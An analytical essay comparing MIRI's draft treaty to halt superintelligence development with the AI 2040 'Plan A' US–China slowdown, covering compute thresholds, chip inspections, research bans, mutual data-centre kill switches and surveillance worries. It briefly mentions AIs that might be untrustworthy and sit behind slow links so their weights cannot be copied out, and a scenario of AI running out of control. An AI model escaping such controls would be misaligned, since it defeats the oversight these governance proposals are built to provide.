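For years, people at MIRI thought an international ban was much less realistic than even a pivotal act, in which an aligned AI would stop others from building dangerous ones. They thought governments were very unlikely to agree on a ban and enforce it. But in late 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Three years later, MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time.

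After the release of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's TIME article, politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. It still thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but chose them because its other options looked worse. As a fallback, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop AI development later if they decided to.

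Whether MIRI has given up on pivotal acts depends on the definition. In one online exchange, a participant argued that a pivotal act doesn't require anyone to act alone, and that "a conventional moratorium that actually helps is also a pivotal act". Arbital's definition supports this if the moratorium leads to something decisive. The other participant reserved the term for acts that use extremely powerful tools and take existing institutions by surprise, and expected such acts to destroy trust and increase conflict.

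This disagreement is partly about words, but the first participant also thought a moratorium enforced with today's tools probably wouldn't last until alignment researchers were ready. Limited AIs might help by improving computer security and the control of chips. If that is right, a treaty may avoid the surprise attack but still need ever stronger enforcement.

### What the agreement would control

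Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented a revised version with fifteen articles. A shorter conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) followed in July 2026 with the same core rules:

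| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing AI with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at the scale companies had already reached. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AIs by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit compute instead.

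A developer who wants to train an AI in the middle band must hand over all the code and data and estimate how much compute the run will take. Inspectors from the United States and China then visit the site, and the run can begin only after both have approved it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an official whitelist, and the inspectors' organisation can pause the run if the AI shows worrying abilities.

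The limit on clusters reinforces the limits on training. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, so an unmonitored cluster of sixteen, running at half its maximum speed, does 1.6 × 10¹⁶. It could reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which training is unrestricted, in about a week, but would have to run non-stop for two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which training is forbidden. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory.

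Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Countries would have 120 days to locate all their larger clusters and move them into declared sites. MIRI expects inspectors to begin monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. It allows two years to make sure that no smaller clusters remain hidden.

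Smaller clusters require more intrusive searches. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use seven megawatts, and a satellite can spot the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen use only about 11 kilowatts, so the police would rely more on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, and sting operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

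The agreement also covers new AI chips. Inspectors would track each one from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. At the sites, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, slow the connections between chips, or rerun a sample of the work to check what the operators had told them. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operators would have to switch the chips off.

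Much of this monitoring is needed because the authors want to keep the chips. They considered destroying them all and closing the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and inspectors would have far fewer machines to check. But the world would lose the use of existing AI in medicine, science and business.

### How the limits would fall

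Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Suppose that a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is just small enough to be safe today. After a year, developers can do the same training with a third of the compute, so the limit must fall to a third as well. After *t* years it is 16 ÷ 3ᵗ, and the ban on training has to come down at the same rate:

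| Years of progress | Cluster limit (H100-equivalents) | Training limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 0.07 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

The hardware limit would fall below a single H100 in the third year. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the better home computers would exceed the limit after about three and a half years and weaker ones after just over four and a half. The training limit would reach 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), and the ban would then cover runs that nobody has to report under the original rules.

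The threefold figure is a historical average from a study published in 2024. The older OpenAI analysis that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed gives only about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the cluster limit would fall below one H100 after a little over five years instead of two and a half. If progress sped up to tenfold a year, the limit would get there in less than fifteen months.

Progress may be faster than in the past, because developers have learned to get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and AIs may take over more of the research. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar discovery during the ban would immediately require lowering the cluster limit from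 16 to about two, perhaps before inspectors had heard of the discovery. The threefold figure may therefore be too low for the present race. But progress would probably slow without large experiments, so the figure may be too high under a ban on large training runs.

The limits also contain a safety margin. One reader of the agreement noted that the largest training runs had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed maximum, without causing a catastrophe. Assuming a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, the reader calculated that a limit of about 64 H100s would make a forbidden run take 50 years. Someone replied that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the last 50 years. At a rate of threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes only about two years.

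If AIs trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are safe, the 500-fold margin would last about five years and eight months, and the limit of 10²⁴ could stay unchanged until then. This would make the problem less urgent than the table suggests. But the authors want a ban that can last for decades, and no fixed limit on chips would stay effective that long if algorithms kept improving.

### Banning research instead of watching homes

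Scher and colleagues expect that the falling limits would eventually require monitoring home computers. They doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked. To avoid the need for it, they propose banning research into better methods for training general-purpose AIs and ways to spread training over many small sites, as well as the design or manufacture of better AI chips.

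This replaces one kind of growth with another, because inspectors can stay in data centres and out of people's homes, but the agreement now covers ideas. Countries would forbid people to conduct, fund, publish or teach the banned research. Each would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research or who do related work, and check where they are employed. They could also place permanent auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from the banned research.

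This would involve fewer people than watching every computer. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. If each person on the list had four interviews a year and each official could do 200, it would take 100 officials to cover the 5,000 researchers, 1,400 to cover the conference-goers, and 200,000 to cover 10 million people. The research ban can stay small only while few people are able to make important discoveries.

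For those on the list, though, it would be more intrusive than a chip inspection, because officials would ask what they are thinking about. It would also be easier to evade. A large secret project needs staff and chips, and MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice one. But MIRI admits that a few people with ordinary computers could explore an entirely different approach to AI without attracting attention.

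The research ban would have to work extremely well to keep the chip limits stable for decades. Even if it stopped nine tenths of algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed fell threefold every ten years instead of every year, the cluster limit would still have to fall below one H100 after about 25 years (10 × log 16 ÷ log 3). The draft treaty allows for some progress despite the ban by letting the organisation lower its limits when it finds in tests that small AIs are becoming more capable. The agreement therefore relies on the research ban to delay wider surveillance, and would need that surveillance if AI were still dangerous when the delay ended.

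By the test for required growth, there is a good case for restricting research. The chip limits fail at their original aim if research continues, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the case depends on the aim being a long halt. For a pause of one or two years, the safety margin might be enough without restricting research.

MIRI also cites precedents for restricting research. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Until 1996, the United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on encryption. These examples show that governments can restrict research for a long time, but they give less reason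 to think governments can keep it secret when thousands of people in many countries already know the basics, as they do in AI.

### Carve-outs and the limits of authority

Several provisions are meant to keep the agreement narrow. The organisation can approve exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on a specific application remains allowed if it doesn't advance general abilities. Owners keep their chips, and owners of small clusters can still use them remotely after they are moved to a monitored site, much as cloud computing customers do now.

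An exception for medical AI, like the biology exemption in Yudkowsky's TIME article, would require inspectors to look inside the exempt projects. But countries may negotiate lighter inspections at military and intelligence sites to protect their secrets, and a government that wanted to cheat would naturally choose one of those sites.

The scope of the research ban depends on who defines it. One reader summarised the arrangement as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and then bans it. A co-author replied that the team had no good answers yet about the details and might spend a couple of months on them. Until those details are settled, researchers can't know whether their work would be legal. Alignment research is especially hard to classify, because a method for making an AI follow instructions can also make it more useful. A participant in another discussion gave the example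 of training on human feedback, which began as safety research and led to ChatGPT.

The head of the technical organisation can also change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governments in charge approve it. This is a sensible way to handle a sudden discovery like the transformer, and the time limit is a real protection. But it also means that nobody can tell from the agreement's text what it will cover in the future. A student with a few gaming computers is safe from inspection under the present limits, but could lose that protection if they were lowered.

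The draft treaty's scope narrowed within a few months. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricted any research that would make leading AIs more capable or efficient, along with all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. It also let inspectors monitor the whereabouts of former AI researchers. The November version restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine inspections, and it leaves out the monitoring of researchers' whereabouts.

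The newer version of the agreement covers less research than the earlier one, but its control of computers is more intrusive. Under the earlier version, a developer could start a medium-sized training run if the inspectors hadn't answered within thirty days, unless they had asked for more time. Now the developer can't start until the inspectors approve. The newer version also adds remote shutdown to the list of possible controls on chips, and gives the United States and China everything the inspectors learn.

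### Two governments in charge

Under the earlier draft, a council of fifteen countries would have decided most questions by majority vote. The revised agreement puts the United States and China in charge and requires them to agree on decisions, though other countries could be added. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two and that a small council can react faster. The agreement's organisation would coordinate inspections, but each country would also use its own intelligence services to check the other.

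Requiring both the United States and China to agree protects each from the other and makes it hard for either to use the system for world domination. But it also gives each a veto over investigations of its own conduct. If China suspects a secret site in the United States, a surprise inspection needs the whole council's approval, so the United States could block it. The council is also supposed to review whether an attack on a suspected AI project was necessary and proportionate, but its decisions need the consent of every member, including the attacker.

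Other countries have less say. They can send recommendations and attend a conference every three years, but the council can amend the agreement without their votes. They can't easily stay out either, since countries that don't join lose access to AI chips. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters and chip-making machinery, and it remains a possible target if it then tries to build superintelligence. For these countries, the agreement would look much like the "AGI-powered world government" that critics of pivotal acts feared, except that two governments would be in control and they wouldn't use AGI.

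As with Critch's shutdown system, sharing control does little to prevent function creep inside each country. If Chinese officials used the register of AI researchers to find dissidents, American national security wouldn't suffer, and an American veto in the council wouldn't stop them.

### The worry about government power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the race to build superintelligence is more dangerous. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and there would be few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to prepare institutions for such power.

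This is a strong answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed and a single project to get far ahead. It is weaker if several companies and countries would reach superintelligence at about the same time, because they might keep one another in check. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the race leads to extinction rather than dictatorship. MIRI can then reply more simply that an oppressive government is bad, but people can survive it and perhaps overthrow it.

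Either way, the argument only compares the agreement with the race. It gives no reason to accept weak protections when governments could write stronger ones. The authors mention narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as possible safeguards against abuse at home, but mostly leave the details to each country. They also point out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The new powers would therefore have a precedent, but Cremer and Kemp cite one such precedent, the Patriot Act, as a warning.

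The agreement's most useful protection may be its protection for whistleblowers. Countries must not punish people who report violations, must void any contract that forbids them to speak, and must offer them and their families asylum. The protection covers people who reveal a secret training run or other activities that could seriously threaten human survival. It would probably not cover an official who revealed that the police were misusing the chip register. Governments could extend it to such reports and make it illegal to use the agreement's records for purposes outside the agreement. Neither change would weaken the ban on superintelligence.

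Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on leaders' fear. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that leaders who understand the danger will expect to die, along with their children, if anyone builds superintelligence. They think such leaders would sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because nobody wins a nuclear war.

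Fear of death is a good reason for a government not to build superintelligence, but it doesn't discourage the government from misusing the powers that come with a ban. A ruler who has a critic arrested for supposedly doing forbidden research doesn't make extinction more likely. Fear might even help the ruler, because people who believe that a single secret project could kill everyone will tolerate a great deal of policing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement may require military force, or even war if a country that breaks the ban escalates, but they hope that clear warnings will make this unnecessary.

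### When the ban would end

The agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues say that leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems for years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls prevent misuse. They also want a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These suggestions appear only in the accompanying text, and the articles contain no test that would oblige anyone to end the ban.

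A supporter of Plan A, a rival proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, complained that MIRI's treaty has no good exit plan. A defender replied that the governing council could decide whether to lift the restrictions once developers presented credible evidence that their AI was safe, and that any more specific plan would be make-believe for now. The defender has a point, since nobody knows what a proof of safety for a superintelligence would look like. But the council can only act by agreement, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, even if everyone else accepted the evidence.

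The Plan A supporter's deeper objection was that the ban would slow the research needed to end it. Alignment researchers benefit from more capable AIs, both as assistants and as objects of study, and under the ban they would mostly have to use old or small ones. The defender thought a team with a convincing need for more compute could ask the governing body for it. Both agreed that time alone isn't enough. If the ban doubled the time available but cut the pace of alignment research to a third, researchers would have made a third less progress by the time it ended than they would have made without the ban.

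Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI don't think humans at their present level of ability should try to align a superintelligence at all. They would prefer to make people more intelligent first, for instance by uploading them. Soares thinks officials could judge whether uploading works more easily than whether an AI is safe. Critics think uploading is many decades away, which would mean a very long ban.

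The purpose of the ban could also expand. The paper suggests that leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability before lifting the ban, and the conference version by Scher and colleagues mentions a public statement that calls for "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus. These are reasonable aims, but governments that had stopped AI to prevent extinction would then be keeping it stopped to protect jobs, using powers that people had accepted for a different reason. The ban might also never end if it had to last until every problem AI might cause was solved.

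### Would countries join and comply?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations and voluntary sharing of information about data centres. They think a partial halt would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore extend the ban to countries that never agreed to it.

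One reader asked what superpower would "sign on to shooting itself in the foot like this". The reader argued that if China proposed the agreement, Americans might accuse it of trying to slow them down, and that a president who was worried about superintelligence would still have to persuade politicians and business leaders who weren't. The reader also found the withdrawal terms underdeveloped. One author admitted having little expertise or confidence in those terms, but answered that the agreement is meant for a world in which some leaders are already very worried. Countries would then have to either join and get access to chips for existing AI, or stay outside and get no chips or risk others disrupting their projects.

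That answer explains why small countries might join, but it explains less well why a superpower would stay in after its leaders changed their minds. The agreement allows members to escalate from sanctions to sabotage and then military strikes, but nobody can safely bomb a nuclear power's data centres. The Plan A supporter reported that agreements of this kind often broke down in war games. Proposals for stronger guarantees include switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's large clusters, and placing the most important data centres in other countries. The present draft includes neither.

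Defenders of treaties argue that even an imperfect one can cause a long delay. One pointed out that North Korea, though highly motivated, took 21 years from signing the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to its first nuclear test. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the world has avoided a large nuclear war for eighty years, and think that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough.

However, the comparison with nuclear weapons understates how hard it would be to halt superintelligence. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the world survived, but Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence unacceptable. The materials for a bomb also remain scarce, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling unless the research ban holds. A ban that delayed superintelligence by 21 years would have to stop much smaller projects in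 its last year than in its first.

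## The AI 2040 plan for a verified US–China slowdown

Plan A, the rival to MIRI's draft treaty, has a planned end. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters set it out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story like the group's earlier *AI 2027*, but that scenario was about AI running out of control, while this one describes what the forecasters think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China slow AI down together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

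The AI 2040 team doesn't expect governments to follow the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that team members individually put the chance at 3 to 15%, and objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the story, but the provisions deserve attention anyway, because *AI 2040* tries to confine the controls to AI chips and also says when that would stop being enough.

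### Finding the chips and letting a rival inspect them

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario but isn't a co-author, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The deal has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. Most existing chips are easy to find because they sit in data centres the size of small cities. Inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

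Kokotajlo's team estimates that this search would find 98.5% of the chips. Owners would move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres where the rival country's auditors can check what the machines are doing. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a similar estimate of a few years of serious effort, using special hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks.

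If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents and China has a tenth of them, the 1.5% that China could hide would be 60,000 chips. At full speed, these could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest so far, in a little over three months. MIRI's inspectors would search for clusters as small as 17 chips, but Kokotajlo's team accepts the gap because it calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs.

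### A rising ceiling and a planned end

In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell AIs inside the monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause capability increases when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Because the AIs might not be fully trustworthy, their data centres have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives.

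The plan also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which lets others catch up and gives everyone less reason to race for secret breakthroughs. But from 2030 it bans companies from releasing new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AI 2040 argues that criminals need much less compute to strip the safeguards from a finished model than to train their own from published code.

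Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Treaties decay, as the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia did when tensions over Ukraine rose. The hidden chips might eventually produce something dangerous. And as chips and algorithms improve, training moves from city-sized data centres to academic-grade hardware, which inspectors can't reliably find. He thinks stopping this trend completely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Unlike MIRI's ban, Plan A is supposed to end before academic-grade hardware is enough for training.

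This would be an advantage if alignment researchers kept to the schedule, but nobody can promise that they will. The slowdown is meant to end when people are very certain the AIs are aligned, and AI 2040 gives that year only as a guess. If it took until 2055, governments would have to either end the slowdown before meeting that condition or extend the deal into a period when, by Alexander's own account, data-centre inspections could no longer enforce it.

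Success wouldn't end the controls either. Governments would give the aligned AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes the final say over nuclear weapons, while human politicians continued to make ordinary policy. If those AIs judged that building a safe superintelligence would take until 2100, Alexander would let them wait, so the restriction might last another sixty years with AIs in charge of it.

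### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Inspectors can report cheating but can't stop it, so Kokotajlo's team proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and their chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States. A government that caught the other cheating would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres.

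The two governments would in effect agree in advance to the chip burning in Yudkowsky's example and hold it in reserve. Their consent makes it much less alarming than a surprise attack by a company, and its aim is limited. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists reversibility among the plan's four principles, which means destroying the compute that countries have added since the deal began. Each country would keep a stock of compute in "cold storage" roughly equal to what it had before the deal.

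Nobody has to destroy anything as long as the threat works, but each country has to leave its most valuable machines exposed for a decade. Davidson suggests that the United States keep no troops near Mongolia, because soldiers could defend the data centres long enough for a forbidden project to finish. A third strong country would complicate the plan further. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

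Governments could also use the switch for purposes other than enforcing the deal. Unlike Buterin's soft pause, Plan A requires the power to switch off a single country's chips. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, imagines that China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than America's does. China might then gain from destroying both countries' chips, even if nobody had broken the deal. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would trigger the destruction on a whim.

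1a3orn also thinks the signal for using the switch is too vague. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a government deciding whether an AI project is dangerous would have to rely on experts who often disagree. The scenario contains such a case. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, which would be very profitable but would invalidate safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators approve the method, but American regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and eventually both ban it.

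1a3orn objects that a treaty should supply a procedure for such disputes, as the World Trade Organization does for trade, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. The same author thought that even an unstructured deal would be better than the current race. That may be true, but each government would expose much of its economy to attack by its main rival, and would want to know beforehand how to settle a disagreement peacefully.

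### Factories and robots

A threat to destroy only data centres would soon stop working, because a country could rebuild them. Its rival would have to be able to destroy the chip factories too. Advanced AI might also run billions of robots that quickly build new factories, so Davidson concludes that the robots would have to be just as easy to destroy. This is a strong case under the test for required growth, because destroying the chips gains little time if the robots are safe from attack.

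Plan A therefore restricts AI-run industry to special economic zones, with monitoring similar to that in the data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes limits under which robot and chip production may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States is limited to 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, over a hundred times the world's stock in 2026. Companies trade permits, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

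The limits in AI 2040 also have other purposes. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years, the American economy has grown about nine times as much as the Chinese ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3), and the United States could overpower China. Uncontrolled factories might also produce biological weapons. These dangers are serious, but they go beyond the original aim of keeping anyone from secretly building superintelligence.

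The reviewer expects American politicians to fight over the robot limit, with Democrats wanting it strict to protect jobs and Republicans wanting it loose to create wealth. At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits are worth $16 trillion, and in the scenario the revenue helps to pay every citizen a dividend. Voters who live on that dividend might want to keep the limits after the danger has passed.

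### What would happen to phones and laptops

Alexander answers the plan's critics in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He writes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one and its owner has nothing to register. Linking many small chips together is very inefficient. The largest successful training run spread over many places reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it used proper AI chips.

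Kokotajlo's team estimates that someone who overcame these problems could train one frontier model (one of the most capable AIs) with 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That would be 400 to 800 million machines if the world has 8 billion. Alexander thinks the Chinese government could perhaps enlist that many, but not in secret.

The protection weakens as people buy more devices. With twice as many in the world, 2.5 to 5% of them would be enough. If output seems likely to reach about twice today's level, AI 2040 suggests considering a cap with tradable permits, a redesign that makes consumer chips useless for training AI, or both.

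| Step | When | What an ordinary owner would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and inspections for AI chips | From the start | Almost nothing, except perhaps slightly dearer AI services |
| No new open-weight models | From 2030 | Old models still run at home, but new ones are available only through a company |
| A cap or tax on ordinary devices | If output nears twice today's | New phones and laptops cost more, but nobody needs a licence |
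| Redesigned consumer chips | With the cap or instead of it | New machines can't train AI, and people can buy as many as they like |

Nobody would confiscate an existing laptop at any of these steps. The cap would hurt poorer people who want to buy a new one. If manufacturers had permits for 500 million laptops and 600 million people wanted one, the price would rise until 100 million of them decided not to buy.

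A redesign would avoid this, and Alexander thinks it more likely. But officials would have to approve chip designs and decide what counts as training an AI. They would also have to prevent owners from undoing the restriction, or accept that some would. A student who trains small models at home could not do so on a new machine, even if the work was harmless.

Alexander suggests that governments might never need this step if AI doesn't cause an economic boom. But he calculates that even at its present growth rate, output will double by the mid-2030s, several years before the plan is due to end. In the scenario, the American economy grows by over 80% a year from 2033, and an industry growing that fast would double its output in about fourteen months. Plan A therefore seems likely to include control of consumer hardware.

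The trigger may also come too late, because it depends on how many devices people make, not on how well they can be used. At the threefold yearly progress in algorithms that Scher and colleagues assume, a task that needs 5 to 10% of today's devices would need only about 0.1% of them in four years, or some 8 million machines. Plan A is meant to slow this progress, but if it failed, governments would have to restrict home computers much sooner.

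### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander distinguishes the direct harms of a regulation from the harms of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who enjoy the drug, but enforcing it has also led to police raids without warning, street searches and the rise of violent drug cartels. He argues that critics who call Plan A a surveillance state mean the harms of enforcement, and that they should explain why paperwork for chip factories would produce them.

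He expects the direct cost to be small, perhaps adding a few percent to the price of AI chips. The price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in seven weeks.

To show how much of a burden enforcement might be, he compares AI chips to controlled medicines such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Factories that make Xanax have to register and accept inspections, pharmacies have to prove they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors across the state can consult. As a psychiatrist, he finds the system extremely annoying, because doctors have to fill in forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients sometimes miss their medicine. But a month's supply costs only $14, and most people never notice the rules. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

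He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. He bases this on three guesses: his own (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). He adds that companies already face some similar rules, since the American government required checks on customers when it began to allow more chip exports to China in January 2026, a change described in IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

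The comparison suggests that enforcement need not begin with inspectors in every home, but it is less reassuring about later years. Xanax and cocaine fall under the same American law, enforced by the same agency. Enforcement is mild where licensed factories supply most of the market and harsher where people can produce and sell the drug outside the system. AI chips resemble Xanax today, but if people could train dangerous AIs on ordinary computers, enforcement might start to look more like the war on cocaine.

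Alexander concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. He doubts that it would change much, because recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. He also stresses that nobody would search computers for old models. AI 2040 hopes that published algorithms will serve a similar purpose to open-weight models by letting many companies build comparable AIs. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

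He is less hopeful than they are. A government could adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, and drop the duty to publish algorithms, which spreads it, because the two rules are separate.

### Surveillance inside the data centres

Most of Alexander's defence is about who owns chips, but 1a3orn is more worried about governments monitoring the data that passes through them. Under Plan A, monitoring devices on the optical cables in data centres would let governments read what people ask an AI and what it answers. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, as AI 2040 predicts, the monitoring would expose almost everything. 1a3orn compares it to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

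The plan protects some privacy by requiring zero data retention for certain consumer services, which means that companies don't store conversations. But it limits this guarantee to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. If the world used all of this capacity, one millionth of it would have the full guarantee. For a population of 8 billion, that is one H100-equivalent per 80,000 people.

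1a3orn also complains that nothing forces governments to keep the promise. The United States can destroy China's data centres if China trains a forbidden AI, but either government has little reason to care if the other starts storing its own citizens' conversations. Another participant in the discussion argued more generally that any plan to spread power has a nearly identical alternative in which the people in charge keep the power for themselves, and that they will prefer the alternative. The author who replied said that there are degrees of concentration, and that leaving power with several governments, some of them democratic, is much better than leaving it with one global dictator.

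He also argued that surveillance would probably be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did. He conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. If so, the plan doesn't require these added restrictions, and governments could leave them out.

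A more sympathetic reader noted that the American government can already demand conversations from AI companies, and that companies in different countries might compete to offer privacy. 1a3orn was not convinced, arguing that open-weight models let a small company run an AI on servers it controls, and that they give everyone an alternative if surveillance gets worse. Someone else added that access through the hardware goes much further than a legal demand, which at least requires the government to give another party a reason.

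Engineers might find ways to check an AI company without reading its customers' messages. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that keeps confidential data inside the monitored building and releases only information that the parties have agreed on beforehand. This would protect users well against foreign inspectors, but less well if the two governments later agreed to release more.

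### Krier's objection to state power

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, published nine objections to Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers them. Krier argues that the worst horrors of the past came from states much more often than from companies. Plan A would give states taps on AI networks and the ability to shut down most training compute, with little to stop them from misusing either. In his view, the inspection system would catch countries that break the deal but wouldn't prevent abuse by governments that keep it.

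Krier would rather let societies adapt by trial and error, with strict precautions only for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He notes that AI companies already use many of the plan's safety measures, and that researchers would know much less if they had paused at GPT-2, an early language model. He also doubts that compulsory publication would help others catch up for long, because companies would have less reason to innovate.

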